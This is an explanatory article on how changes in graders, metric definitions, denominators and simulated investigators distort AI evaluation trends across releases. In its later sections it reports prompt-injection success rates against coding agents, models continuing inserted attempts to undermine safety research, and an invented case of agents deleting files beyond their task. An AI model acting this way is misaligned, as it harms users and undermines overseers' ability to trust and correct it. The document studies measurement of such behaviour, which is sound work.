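| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw grades put the wrong model ahead, and a shared correction made the error worse, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately gave intervals about 100 points wide. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, though it overstated the lead. PPI++ starts from a model's score on its human-labelled answers and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's average scores on the unlabelled and labelled answers. It relies less on the grader when the grader is poor, but it needs human-labelled answers from every model.

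An evaluator can't always predict this problem. On the mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, Fiedler found no clear difference between the models in either grader's J value. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind, by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other.

In safety tests, a newer model can falsely appear safer if its violations are harder for the grader to spot. Suppose both models violate in 2% of cases, but the grader catches 80% of the old model's violations and only 50% of the new one's. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the observed violation rate falls from 2.58% to 1.98%. If the developer reran the old model on an identical setup, it would see the same false improvement. Human labels on the new model's transcripts can reveal the error.

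### Three ways a new grader can differ

The formulas so far reduce a grader to two error rates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines how scores on individual items change when a newer version of the same model takes over as grader. To test the common belief that newer graders are harsher, Zhang and Yang used three pairs of openly available models with frozen weights. Both versions in each pair scored the same machine-learning research proposals, which came from conference submissions whose flaws human reviewers had identified. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, and another 300 formed the pool. Zhang and Yang fixed the main tests before generating the scores.

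They model a grader as

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the grader's assessments of an item on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight it gives each criterion, b for its general leniency, and g for the step that turns the result into a score. A new version can change each part, and each change calls for a different remedy:

- *Moved origin* (b changes). Every item moves up or down together and keeps its rank. The evaluator can calibrate, meaning convert old scores to the new scale with a formula.
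- *Changed order* (w changes). Some items overtake others. Two items with the same old score can get different new ones, so no formula applied to old scores will recover the new ones. The evaluator has to rescore the items or keep the old grader.
- *Lost resolution* (g flattens). Almost every item gets the same score. The evaluator should not use the new grader for this task.

Some safety tests count a transcript as a violation when its score crosses a threshold. If a new grader shifted every score by the same amount, the number of violations would change. If it ranked the transcripts differently, different transcripts would count as violations. If it gave nearly all transcripts the same score, nearly all of them would fall on one side of the threshold. The grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate would then be almost equal, and the correction for grader error would fail.

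The three pairs differed in just these ways. The table gives average shifts, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. "Separation" is the gap between sound and flawed anchors, also in SD.

| Old and new grader | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation | Tied pairs | Top 30% replaced | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 18% | 37% | Moved origin |
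| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 26% | 39% | Changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 86% | 59% | Lost resolution |

Qwen's shift was consistent, and a formula fitted to 40 or more proposals from the pool typically removed about three quarters of it or more. This corrects an average but does little for individual scores. Even a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how much each proposal's score moved.

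Gemma's average scores shifted only slightly across the pool, which could be chance, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. Whether the new grader looks harsh or generous would therefore depend on how many weak and strong items the suite contains. This means a change of grader can interact with a change of prompts.

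The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed at converting its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. On 48 pieces of code, the same version's scores did not collapse to a single value, though they were 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor's. Testing the grader only on code would therefore not have revealed how it scores proposals.

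Different access to basic facts doesn't explain the gap. To test whether the newer versions simply knew more, Zhang and Yang gave the Qwen and Gemma versions the same facts about each proposal. The gap narrowed by 0.06 SD on average, with an interval that included zero, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. Facts selected by experts might have narrowed it more.

Graders also disagree with themselves from one run to the next. By scoring the pool again with each version, Zhang and Yang found that the version change replaced more of the top 30% than repetition did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. (Total replacement in this second analysis ranged from 34% to 52%, so these figures do not subtract neatly from those in the table.)

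One proposed check runs about 200 grader calls on human-labelled anchors before a new grader goes into use. It first tests for lost resolution, and the evaluator rejects the grader if more than half the scores are identical or the separation is below 0.30. It then tests for changed order. If the old and new graders agree on the order of items less than either agrees with itself, the evaluator keeps the old grader or rescores. Finally, it tests for a moved origin. If only the verdicts at the threshold change, in more than 10% of cases, calibration is enough.

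Zhang and Yang set the thresholds in advance and tried the check on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one. Both pairs passed the test for lost resolution and triggered calibration. The two GPT versions placed 33% of the proposals in the pool on opposite sides of the threshold, and calibration on the anchors reduced this to 19%.

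These results refute the idea that newer graders are always harsher, but they support calibration less strongly. By the check's second test, the ranking also changed between Qwen versions, because their agreement with each other was 0.61, where 1 means an identical ranking, while each version agreed with itself at about 0.7. The GPT pair also fell slightly short on the anchors, with agreement of 0.85 between versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for each version with itself. Read strictly, the rule would require rescoring in both cases. Rescoring is the safer default, and calibration is best kept for cases where only an average matters and the old items are no longer available.

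### Newer graders are not always more accurate

Upgrading a grader model doesn't guarantee better grading. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases as graders on four sets of human judgements. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before, and no grader was the best on all four sets.

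Stronger graders were less biased but still made avoidable mistakes. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the smallest Qwen3's verdict 32% of the time and the newest MiniMax model's 15% of the time. Asking the same grader several times barely helped, because it tended to repeat its errors. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 raised its accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%.

This audit and Zhang and Yang's study measure different things. Two graders can both be 85% accurate and still disagree on 30% of yes-or-no cases, if their mistakes fall on different cases. So although accuracy stayed flat across the MiniMax releases, exchanging one for another could still change scores. Of the six graders that Zhang and Yang froze, Gemma 4 disrupted the ranking most, even though its scores best matched human reviewers' ratings of soundness, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for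 the others.

Yang and colleagues also found that in their experiment where two graders debated, their own parser had counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. Because they had not kept the raw replies, they could not tell how much of the large change they measured came from the debate. They recommend that evaluators log raw outputs, parsing failures and the rule for handling those failures.

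### Detecting a grader that changes unannounced

A company that grades its product with another company's model through an online service may get a new version of that model without notice. If the product's scores then fall, either the product or the grader could be the cause. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchor items, which are stored answers labelled by humans. Because these answers don't change, only a change in the grader can alter the gap between its scores and the human labels.

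In Li's design, a cheap grader scores every new answer, a stronger one scores a sample, and a first test watches for falls in quality. After every fifth answer, the strong grader also rescores a random anchor, which feeds a second test. That test works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. It starts with one unit of money, and each anchor multiplies the total by

1 + λ × (q₀ − g)

where g is the gap between the grader's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q₀ is its average before monitoring began, and λ is a stake chosen from earlier results only. This version bets on a stricter grader, and one with the sign reversed bets on a more lenient one. If the grader has not changed, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten such bets, so the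 chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the company looks at the results.

An ordinary significance test raises too many false alarms if the company repeats it after every observation. Li ran a rolling test at the 5% level on streams of scores where nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them. The betting test did so in 3%.

The *attribution rule* combines the two tests. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the quality test, or within a set number of answers after it, the verdict is that the grader changed. If only the quality test has raised an alarm by the end of that waiting period, the verdict is that the product got worse. The waiting period matters because a stricter grader also lowers the product's scores and can set off the quality test first.

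Li tested two real changes of grader, each in 60 simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with the grader changing after the first 300. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams of each type. It never attributed the change to the product, but the quality test detects only falling scores, so a more lenient grader could not have triggered it.

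For the second change, a harder test, Li kept the same grader model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. In half of the runs, the product also got worse. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the rule correctly reported a changed grader in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. With a period of 50, it wrongly attributed the change to the product alone in 29 of the chatbot runs. When both the grader and the product have changed, the rule reports only the grader change, and the company has to re-establish its baseline before it can judge the product.

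Li acknowledges that the human labels can go out of date and that a change confined to one topic is hard to detect, because the test pools all topics. The test could also miss a grader that becomes stricter on weak items and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma did in Zhang and Yang's results, because it tracks the average difference from human labels, which might barely move. To detect such a change, an evaluator would need to compare scores item by item, or at least separately for good and bad anchors. Anchors made from old models' answers also can't show whether the grader makes new kinds of error on a new model's answers.

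A developer that replaces a grader on purpose can score every anchor with both graders on the same day and compare the results directly, so it doesn't need a sequential test.

### Freezing, upgrading and rescoring

Keeping the old grader is the simplest way to keep scores comparable across releases. Even a mediocre grader can rank releases correctly if its errors stay the same. But a developer can freeze a grader completely only if it controls the weights, because, as Zhang and Yang point out, a provider can change how it serves even a dated version of a model. The bigger problem is that the models under test keep changing. A grader from two years ago may miss violations buried in a long agent transcript, and if it misses more with each release, the models will appear to improve steadily even if they haven't.

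Upgrading deals with that problem but makes new scores incomparable with old ones, unless the developer also *rescores stored transcripts* by running the new grader on the old model's saved answers. Both models then have scores from the same grader. Because the transcripts are identical, the change in the old model's score measures the effect of the grader alone. In the earlier example, rescoring would raise the old model from 2.58% to 4.74% and show that the new model's 3.87% is an improvement. Rescoring works even after the developer has retired the old model, because that model doesn't have to run again. It is also cheap for short answers. Li reports a price of about 0.16 cents per call for a strong grader, so 10,000 calls would cost about $16, though long agent transcripts would cost far more.

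The developer should compare individual verdicts as well as totals. If the new grader drops 100 flags and adds 100 others, the rate stays the same even though the grader is flagging different transcripts. People can label a sample of the transcripts on which the graders disagree to find out which grader is right more often. They should also label some on which the graders agree, since both may make the same mistakes. As Fiedler notes, an evaluator can estimate a new grader's error rates without new labelling by running it on the old calibration set.

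Rescoring works only if the developer kept everything the grader needs, including tool results and the final state of any files. Even then, a grader with web access may find different pages than it would have found at the time of the test. And if the old grader's scores guided an attacker during the test, or another model conducted the conversation, rescoring doesn't remove that influence from the stored transcript.

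No laboratory appears to have published safety scores for the same transcripts from both an old and a new grader. The closest case may be the GPT-6 Astra card. In a change log entry dated September 22, 2026, OpenAI says it updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. Readers therefore have two sets of results for one model, but the entry doesn't specify whether the graders changed. If they did, rescoring the original transcripts with the new graders would separate their effect from that of any new scenarios.

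## Changed metric definitions and denominators

A developer can change a published metric without changing the prompts, the grader or any stored verdict, because the metric also depends on how the verdicts are combined. The developer has to choose what counts as a violation and what total to divide by. Two reasonable sets of choices can produce opposite trends from the same transcripts.

The severity threshold for counting misbehaviour can determine whether a new release appears worse than the last. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking each continued the same internal coding sessions, and a monitoring model rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Both models reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached 4. At the lower levels, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several categories. A developer would report this decline if it counted every rating above 0,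 but not if it counted only ratings of 3 and above.

### Names and contents of categories

OpenAI renamed the "violence" category "gore" in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) to distinguish graphic content from requests for help with violent crime. OpenAI states that only the name changed, so scores under the two names belong to one series.

In the same card, OpenAI merged its "harassment" category into "hate" and kept the name "hate". A reader who matches rows by name would wrongly treat the old and new "hate" categories as equivalent, and would also miss that the renamed category in the previous example continues an earlier one.

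The definition of a violation within a category can also be in doubt. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% in the hate category in April 2026, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, and if they were scored as acceptable, some or all of the 7.5-point fall would disappear. OpenAI added a footnote but did not publish a corrected score. A fair correction would have to cover both models, since GPT-5.4 Thinking may also have lost points on translations.

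### Adjusting for the length of answers

HealthBench is a test of conversations about health in which a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet them, so a model can raise its score by writing more. In April 2026 OpenAI began to report scores adjusted for length. It ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much the score rises with length, and subtracted that amount:

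adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

The length-adjusted HealthBench score depends on the number of characters in the final answer. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, a longer one loses 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate. The rate is 3.92 points for the harder subset, HealthBench Hard, and 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work.

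OpenAI's August 2026 card reports a raw score of 50.9 for GPT-5.5 Instant, with answers averaging 1,922 characters, and 52.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with answers averaging 1,514 characters. The length adjustment adds 0.5 points to GPT-5.5 Instant's score and 2.9 to Sol's, which gives the published scores of 51.4 and 55.0. Sol's lead grows from 1.2 points to 3.6 entirely because its answers are shorter.

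In other comparisons the adjustment reverses the direction of the trend:

| Models compared | Test | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant → GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench | 50.9 → 52.1 (+1.2) | 1,922 → 1,514 | 51.4 → 55.0 (+3.6) |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | HealthBench | 63.1 → 64.2 (+1.1) | 2,904 → 4,222 | 57.7 → 50.9 (−6.8) |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.4 | HealthBench | 64.2 → 55.7 (−8.5) | 4,222 → 2,275 | 50.9 → 54.0 (+3.1) |
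| GPT-5.1 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | HealthBench Hard | 23.0 → 21.3 (−1.7) | 2,181 → 1,794 | 21.6 → 22.9 (+1.3) |

The adjusted score is best read as a prediction of what the model would score if its answers averaged 2,000 characters. GPT-5.1's answers averaged more than twice that, so the adjustment removes an advantage that came from length. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were already under 2,000 characters, so Sol gained a bonus by writing even less, rather than avoiding a penalty. The bonus assumes that Sol would have met more criteria had it written more, which OpenAI could test by running it at a higher verbosity setting. The linear adjustment can't hold at every length, since it would give an empty answer a 12-point bonus.

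The assumption matters even more for other developers' models. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies OpenAI's rates to KMed-31B, whose answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjusted scores are 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Undoing the adjustment gives raw scores of roughly 42 and 39, so KMed-31B leads by about 3 points on the raw metric and trails by 16 on the adjusted one. How much of KMed-31B's 16-point penalty is fair depends on whether it gains as much from extra text as OpenAI's models do, which can't be determined from a slope measured on OpenAI's models.

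Once length affects the score, developers also have a reason to shorten their models' answers. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system of several cooperating agents that was instructed to keep answers to around 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Average length on HealthBench Professional fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. OpenAI's length adjustment would raise the score by 4.7 points for that reduction alone, if the answers lost no content. In *MDIA*'s data, though, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest rubric scores because they left out required items.

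OpenAI introduced the length adjustment together with an updated implementation of HealthBench, so a new adjusted score differs from an old raw one in both the adjustment and the implementation. To address this, OpenAI recomputed earlier models' scores and published the raw score and average length beside each adjusted score. Readers can use these figures to undo the adjustment or find errors. For example, the April card gives GPT-5.5's average length on HealthBench Professional as 3,818 characters in the table and 3,893 in the text, and only the table's figure is consistent with the published score.

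### Successes per attempt and per scenario

Tests that give an attacker many tries can report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Anthropic publishes both for prompt-injection attacks on coding agents by Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same test scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 per model. With thinking on, and without the extra probes that look for injected instructions, the results were:

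| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 9.26% (about 741) | 2.68% (about 214) |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Successes per breached scenario | about 24 | about 8 |

Fable 5.1 looks more than three times as vulnerable when measured per attempt, but the per-scenario rates are 78% and 68%, a difference of about one standard error if the scenarios are independent.

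Suppose an attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The expected rates are then:

Per attempt: the average of pᵢ

Per scenario: the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)²⁰⁰

The attempt rate estimates the risk from an attacker who gets a single try, perhaps because a failed attack would alert the defenders. The scenario rate estimates how often an attacker with 200 tries gets in at least once. If each try has a 1% chance of success, that attacker gets in 87% of the time, and at 10% per try the attacker practically always does, so the scenario rate hides most of a tenfold difference in vulnerability. With 10 tries instead of 200, the chance of a breach at 1% per try falls from 87% to 10%, so a developer that changed the number of tries between releases would change the scenario rate even if the model stayed the same.

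Comparing the two rates shows that successful attacks were concentrated in some scenarios. If attacks on Opus 5 had succeeded at the average rate of 2.68% in every scenario, Shade would almost certainly have breached at least 38 of the 40, but it failed to breach 13. Because of this clustering, the 8,000 attempts give a much less precise estimate of the average rate than 8,000 independent trials would.

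In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, Opus 5 had the higher attack success rate per attempt, but Fable 5.1 had the higher rate per scenario. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, while five succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Anthropic rightly treats such small counts as indistinguishable from noise.

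A scenario rate stops being informative when the attacker eventually succeeds in nearly every scenario. Against a stronger version of Shade, the attempt rate was 19% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% for Opus 5, yet the attacker breached 36 of the 40 coding scenarios with Sonnet 5 and all 40 with Opus 5.

Anthropic's figures for the original attacker allow a third denominator, the number of requests that the named model answered itself. A safety classifier diverted 95% of Fable 5.1's answered requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 57% for Opus 5. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The 9.26% figure therefore describes the product with its fallback and provides little evidence about Fable 5.1's own weights. Zero isn't a fair estimate of the success rate against those weights either, because the classifier determined which requests the model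 answered, and those may have carried weaker attacks.

### Counting conversations, replies and claims

In its standard safety tests, OpenAI grades only the model's final reply in a conversation. In its simulated conversations about mental health, it grades every reply and reports the share that comply with its policies. An evaluator could also report the share of conversations that contain any violation.

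Suppose an old and a new model each hold 100 conversations of ten replies. The old model gives bad advice in the last three replies of 10 conversations. The new model gives bad advice in one reply in the middle of each of 20 conversations, then recovers.

| Invented case | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply violates | 10% | 0% |
| Share of all replies that violate | 3% | 2% |
| Conversations with any violation | 10% | 20% |

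Depending on the counting rule, reported violations disappear, fall by a third or double. The measure in the last row is the most relevant if one bad reply could do serious harm, but it also rises with the length of the conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of containing a violation, about 10% of ten-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply conversations will contain at least one.

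A model's factual error rate depends on whether an evaluator counts false claims or replies that contain at least one. OpenAI reports that, on conversations users had flagged for errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. Taken literally, the 23% would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so OpenAI may mean that the share of false claims fell by 23%.

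OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per reply. If each of n claims is false with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that a reply contains an error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With ten claims and a 5% error rate, that chance is 40%. Cutting the error rate by 23% while raising the number of claims to between 12 and 13 brings it to about 39%. So about a quarter more claims per reply could turn a 23% improvement per claim into a 3% improvement per reply. The gap was smaller for the previous release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its replies were 18% less likely to contain an error.

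The claim rate indicates how far to trust a given sentence, while the reply rate is more useful to a reader who will act on the whole answer. A model can lower its reply rate by saying less, so the number of correct claims per reply is also useful. OpenAI published all three measures in its GPT-5 card. A slightly smaller share of claims were false for the older model o3 than for GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of o3's replies contained a major false claim (22.0% against 20.6%). o3 also made more correct claims per reply (7.7 against 6.8). By 2026 OpenAI was reporting replies with at least one factual error of any kind, not only major ones, which would give a higher rate for the same replies and so distort a trend drawn across the two measures.

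### Tasks that fail to run

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks, but published scores often cover fewer. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, and Epoch AI itself uses 484. Evaluators leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their computers, for instance because the tests need network access or software versions conflict.

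OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, based on about 357 solved tasks out of 477. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, so GPT-5's score on all of them would be between 71.5%, if it failed the other 23, and 76.1%, if it solved them. OpenAI later wrote that progress on the benchmark had slowed, citing a rise in the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. If the later score covered all 500 tasks, the rise on the full set was between 4.8 and 9.4 points.

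Those are extremes, and the real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI calculates that the 16 tasks it leaves out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only for a model that solved every other task and none of those 16. In other evaluators' runs, models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's public leaderboard would move only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

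Excluding runs is riskier than excluding tasks, because a run may fail due to something the model did, such as working too slowly. An evaluator can choose which tasks to drop before testing any model, by checking whether the known solution passes. Suppose an old model passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and runs out of time on 10, and a slower successor passes 58, fails 12 and runs out of time on 30. If timeouts count as failures, the score falls from 60% to 58%. If the evaluator drops them, the score rises from 67% to 83%. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of models on five health benchmarks, counts timeouts as failures, along with runs still invalid after retries. That rule can lower a model's score because of a fault in the evaluator's equipment, but it doesn't raise the score when a model fails to finish.

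### GPT-4's apparent decline in 2023

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. When they tested 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's March snapshot almost always guessed prime and its June snapshot almost always guessed composite, so they considered both equally bad at the task.

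Chen and colleagues added composites to the final version of their study, and the drop in accuracy between March and June shrank to 33 points (from 84.0% to 51.1%). A model that answered "composite" nearly every time would get the June score. The March score is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's result. If the March snapshot still classified 97.6% of the primes correctly, it must also have classified about 70% of the composites correctly. The choice of composites may explain the discrepancy, since Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit.

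The all-prime test exaggerated the decline, but a corrected test still showed one. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the remaining decline to the June snapshot often skipping step-by-step reasoning even when the prompt asked for it. On another number puzzle, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% between the March and June snapshots when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% when it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the June snapshot skip the steps, but argued that on primes the March snapshot had only listed the possible divisors without checking them.

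The study's coding result also depended on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues submitted each GPT-4 reply to an online judge exactly as the model wrote it, and the share that ran and passed fell from 52% for the earlier snapshot to 10% for the June one. The June snapshot had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the judge could not run. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the earlier snapshot scored 52% and the June one 70%. Users whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly would therefore have seen the drop, while those who copied the code out by hand would have seen an improvement.

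Formatting can also make a newer model look better than it is. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4's exact-match score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between the same two snapshots. This was partly because the agent software required replies in a fixed format, which the March snapshot did not always follow. In one case, the March snapshot found the right answer, but the software could not read the reply and returned an error.

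## Changed simulated users, auditors and attackers

In some tests, a language model writes part of the test while it runs by playing a user, an investigator or an attacker that the tested model responds to. Changing that language model can change the test even if the developer keeps the same scenarios, grader and metric. The written scenario may be a single sentence, such as "a bookkeeper asks the agent to tidy an invoice folder". The investigator turns it into messages, files and tool results, reads each reply and decides what to send next. Two tested models therefore have different conversations even when they start from the same scenario.

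*Investigator drift* is a change in scores caused by replacing or upgrading the model that converses with the one being tested. Some drift is deliberate, because a weak investigator produces implausible situations that a strong model can recognize as fake. Anthropic hopes to make its investigators more capable along with the models they test.

### Opportunities to misbehave

A model can misbehave only when the conversation gives it an opportunity. Let o be the share of sessions in which an opportunity arises, and m the share of those opportunities that the model takes. Then

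observed rate = o × m

Suppose an old investigator brings 30% of sessions to a point where the agent could delete files it was not asked to touch, and the old model deletes them in 10% of those sessions. A new investigator brings 60% of sessions to that point, and the new model deletes the files in 6% of them.

| Invented case | Sessions with an opportunity | Opportunities taken | Observed rate |
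|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old investigator | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| New model, new investigator | 60% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Old model, new investigator | 60% | 10% | 6.0% |

The published rate rises by a fifth, although the new model is 40% less likely to take an opportunity. Rerunning the old model with the new investigator shows the improvement. The 6.0% in the last row assumes that the old model takes the new opportunities at the same rate as the old ones. If the new investigator also creates more tempting opportunities, the old model's rate would be above 6.0%.

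The first two rows could also occur with the same investigator. Perhaps the old agent often got stuck before it reached the files, and the new one gets that far twice as often. Rerunning the old model would then still give 3.0%, and the increase to 3.6% would be real. Users would see more unwanted deletions per task, even though the new model is more careful each time it could delete something. A model can also prevent an opportunity by behaving well, for instance by asking at the start which files the user wants to keep. So o depends on the model being tested as well as the investigator.

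To estimate o and m separately, someone has to mark the opportunities in the transcripts, including the ones the model passed up. These are easy to miss because a transcript in which nothing went wrong looks like ordinary work, and missing them makes the estimate of m too high.

Testers can also give every model the same opportunity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute did this in tests that Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 4.8. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts to undermine safety research when an early version of Opus 4.8 worked as a research assistant. It then inserted reasoning and actions that made the model appear to have already begun such an attempt. Opus 4.8 continued the attempt in 1% of cases, compared with 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7% for Claude Mythos Preview. No investigator influenced how often the opportunity arose, so these differences are easier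 to attribute to the models. But the models had not written the inserted reasoning, and the institute advises caution partly because these starting points are artificial.

### Anthropic's automated behavioural audit

Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its later assessments include an automated behavioural audit, in which an investigator model explores how the tested model behaves in many scenarios, most of them handwritten. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and insert replies as if the tested model had written them. It can also rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then scores the behaviour out of 10 on several dozen dimensions, such as deception, excessive refusal and reckless use of tools.

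The audit originally used invented environments, and Anthropic gradually added real ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 included pilot investigations in which the model operated a graphical interface. By the Mythos Preview card of April 2026, the investigator could connect the tested model to real tools on isolated computers. Some of these sessions used a simple Linux desktop. Others used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and could include copies of the company's internal code or begin with records of real internal work. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of that card, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios.

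For Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic states that it used the same version of the audit as for Mythos Preview. But it reports 2,600 sessions and about 1,300 scenarios, so the list of scenarios had evidently grown. Anthropic describes one addition, a set of 23 scenarios that begin with real sessions offering particularly good opportunities to subvert the company or its safety work. At two sessions per scenario, these 23 account for about 46 of the 300 extra sessions.

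The investigator had also gained the ability to send new system messages in the middle of a conversation, which Opus 4.8 accepts. If the older models did not accept such messages, the investigator could pressure Opus 4.8 in a way that it could not pressure them. Even a rerun with the same investigator and scenarios would then test the models slightly differently.

By September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had replaced both investigators and added about 800 scenarios. In the table, a "helpful-only" model is a version without safeguards, so it is less likely to refuse to play a malicious user.

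| | Opus 4.8 card (May 2026) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | About 1,300 | About 2,100 |
| Sessions per model | About 2,600 | About 4,100 |
| Investigators | Mythos Preview and helpful-only Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 and helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| Judges | The two investigators | Mythos 5 |
| Real environments | Linux desktop, Claude Code | Linux desktop, Claude Code and other agent software |
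| Older models compared in the text | Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 |

(The entry for the May judges follows the captions to the charts. The description of the method mentions a separate judge model.)

Scores in one of these cards are not directly comparable with scores in the other. Anthropic explains that the judge scores every transcript on almost every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The average on each dimension therefore depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose 100 of 1,300 scenarios bring out some propaganda and score 4, while the rest score 1, for an average of 1.23. Adding 800 unrelated scenarios that also score 1 would lower the average to 1.14 with no change in the model. For this reason, Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

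Such comparisons are sound within a card because Anthropic runs the older models through the current audit. When Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic found that its level of misaligned behaviour was similar to that of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 then scored better than Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 on a variety of measures, according to its card. In September, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

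Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5, which had tied with Opus 4.8, so it is reasonable to guess that Mythos 5.1 is better behaved than Opus 4.8. This guess assumes that Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 would also tie in the September audit, but the new investigators might find a weakness in one of them that the earlier investigators missed.

### The check with two investigators

Anthropic used two investigators for Opus 4.8, partly because one of them, a helpful-only model, was likely to be better at drawing out misuse. It averaged their results and also compared them. The two generally agreed, and switching from one to the other would never have turned a significant result in favour of a model into a significant result against it.

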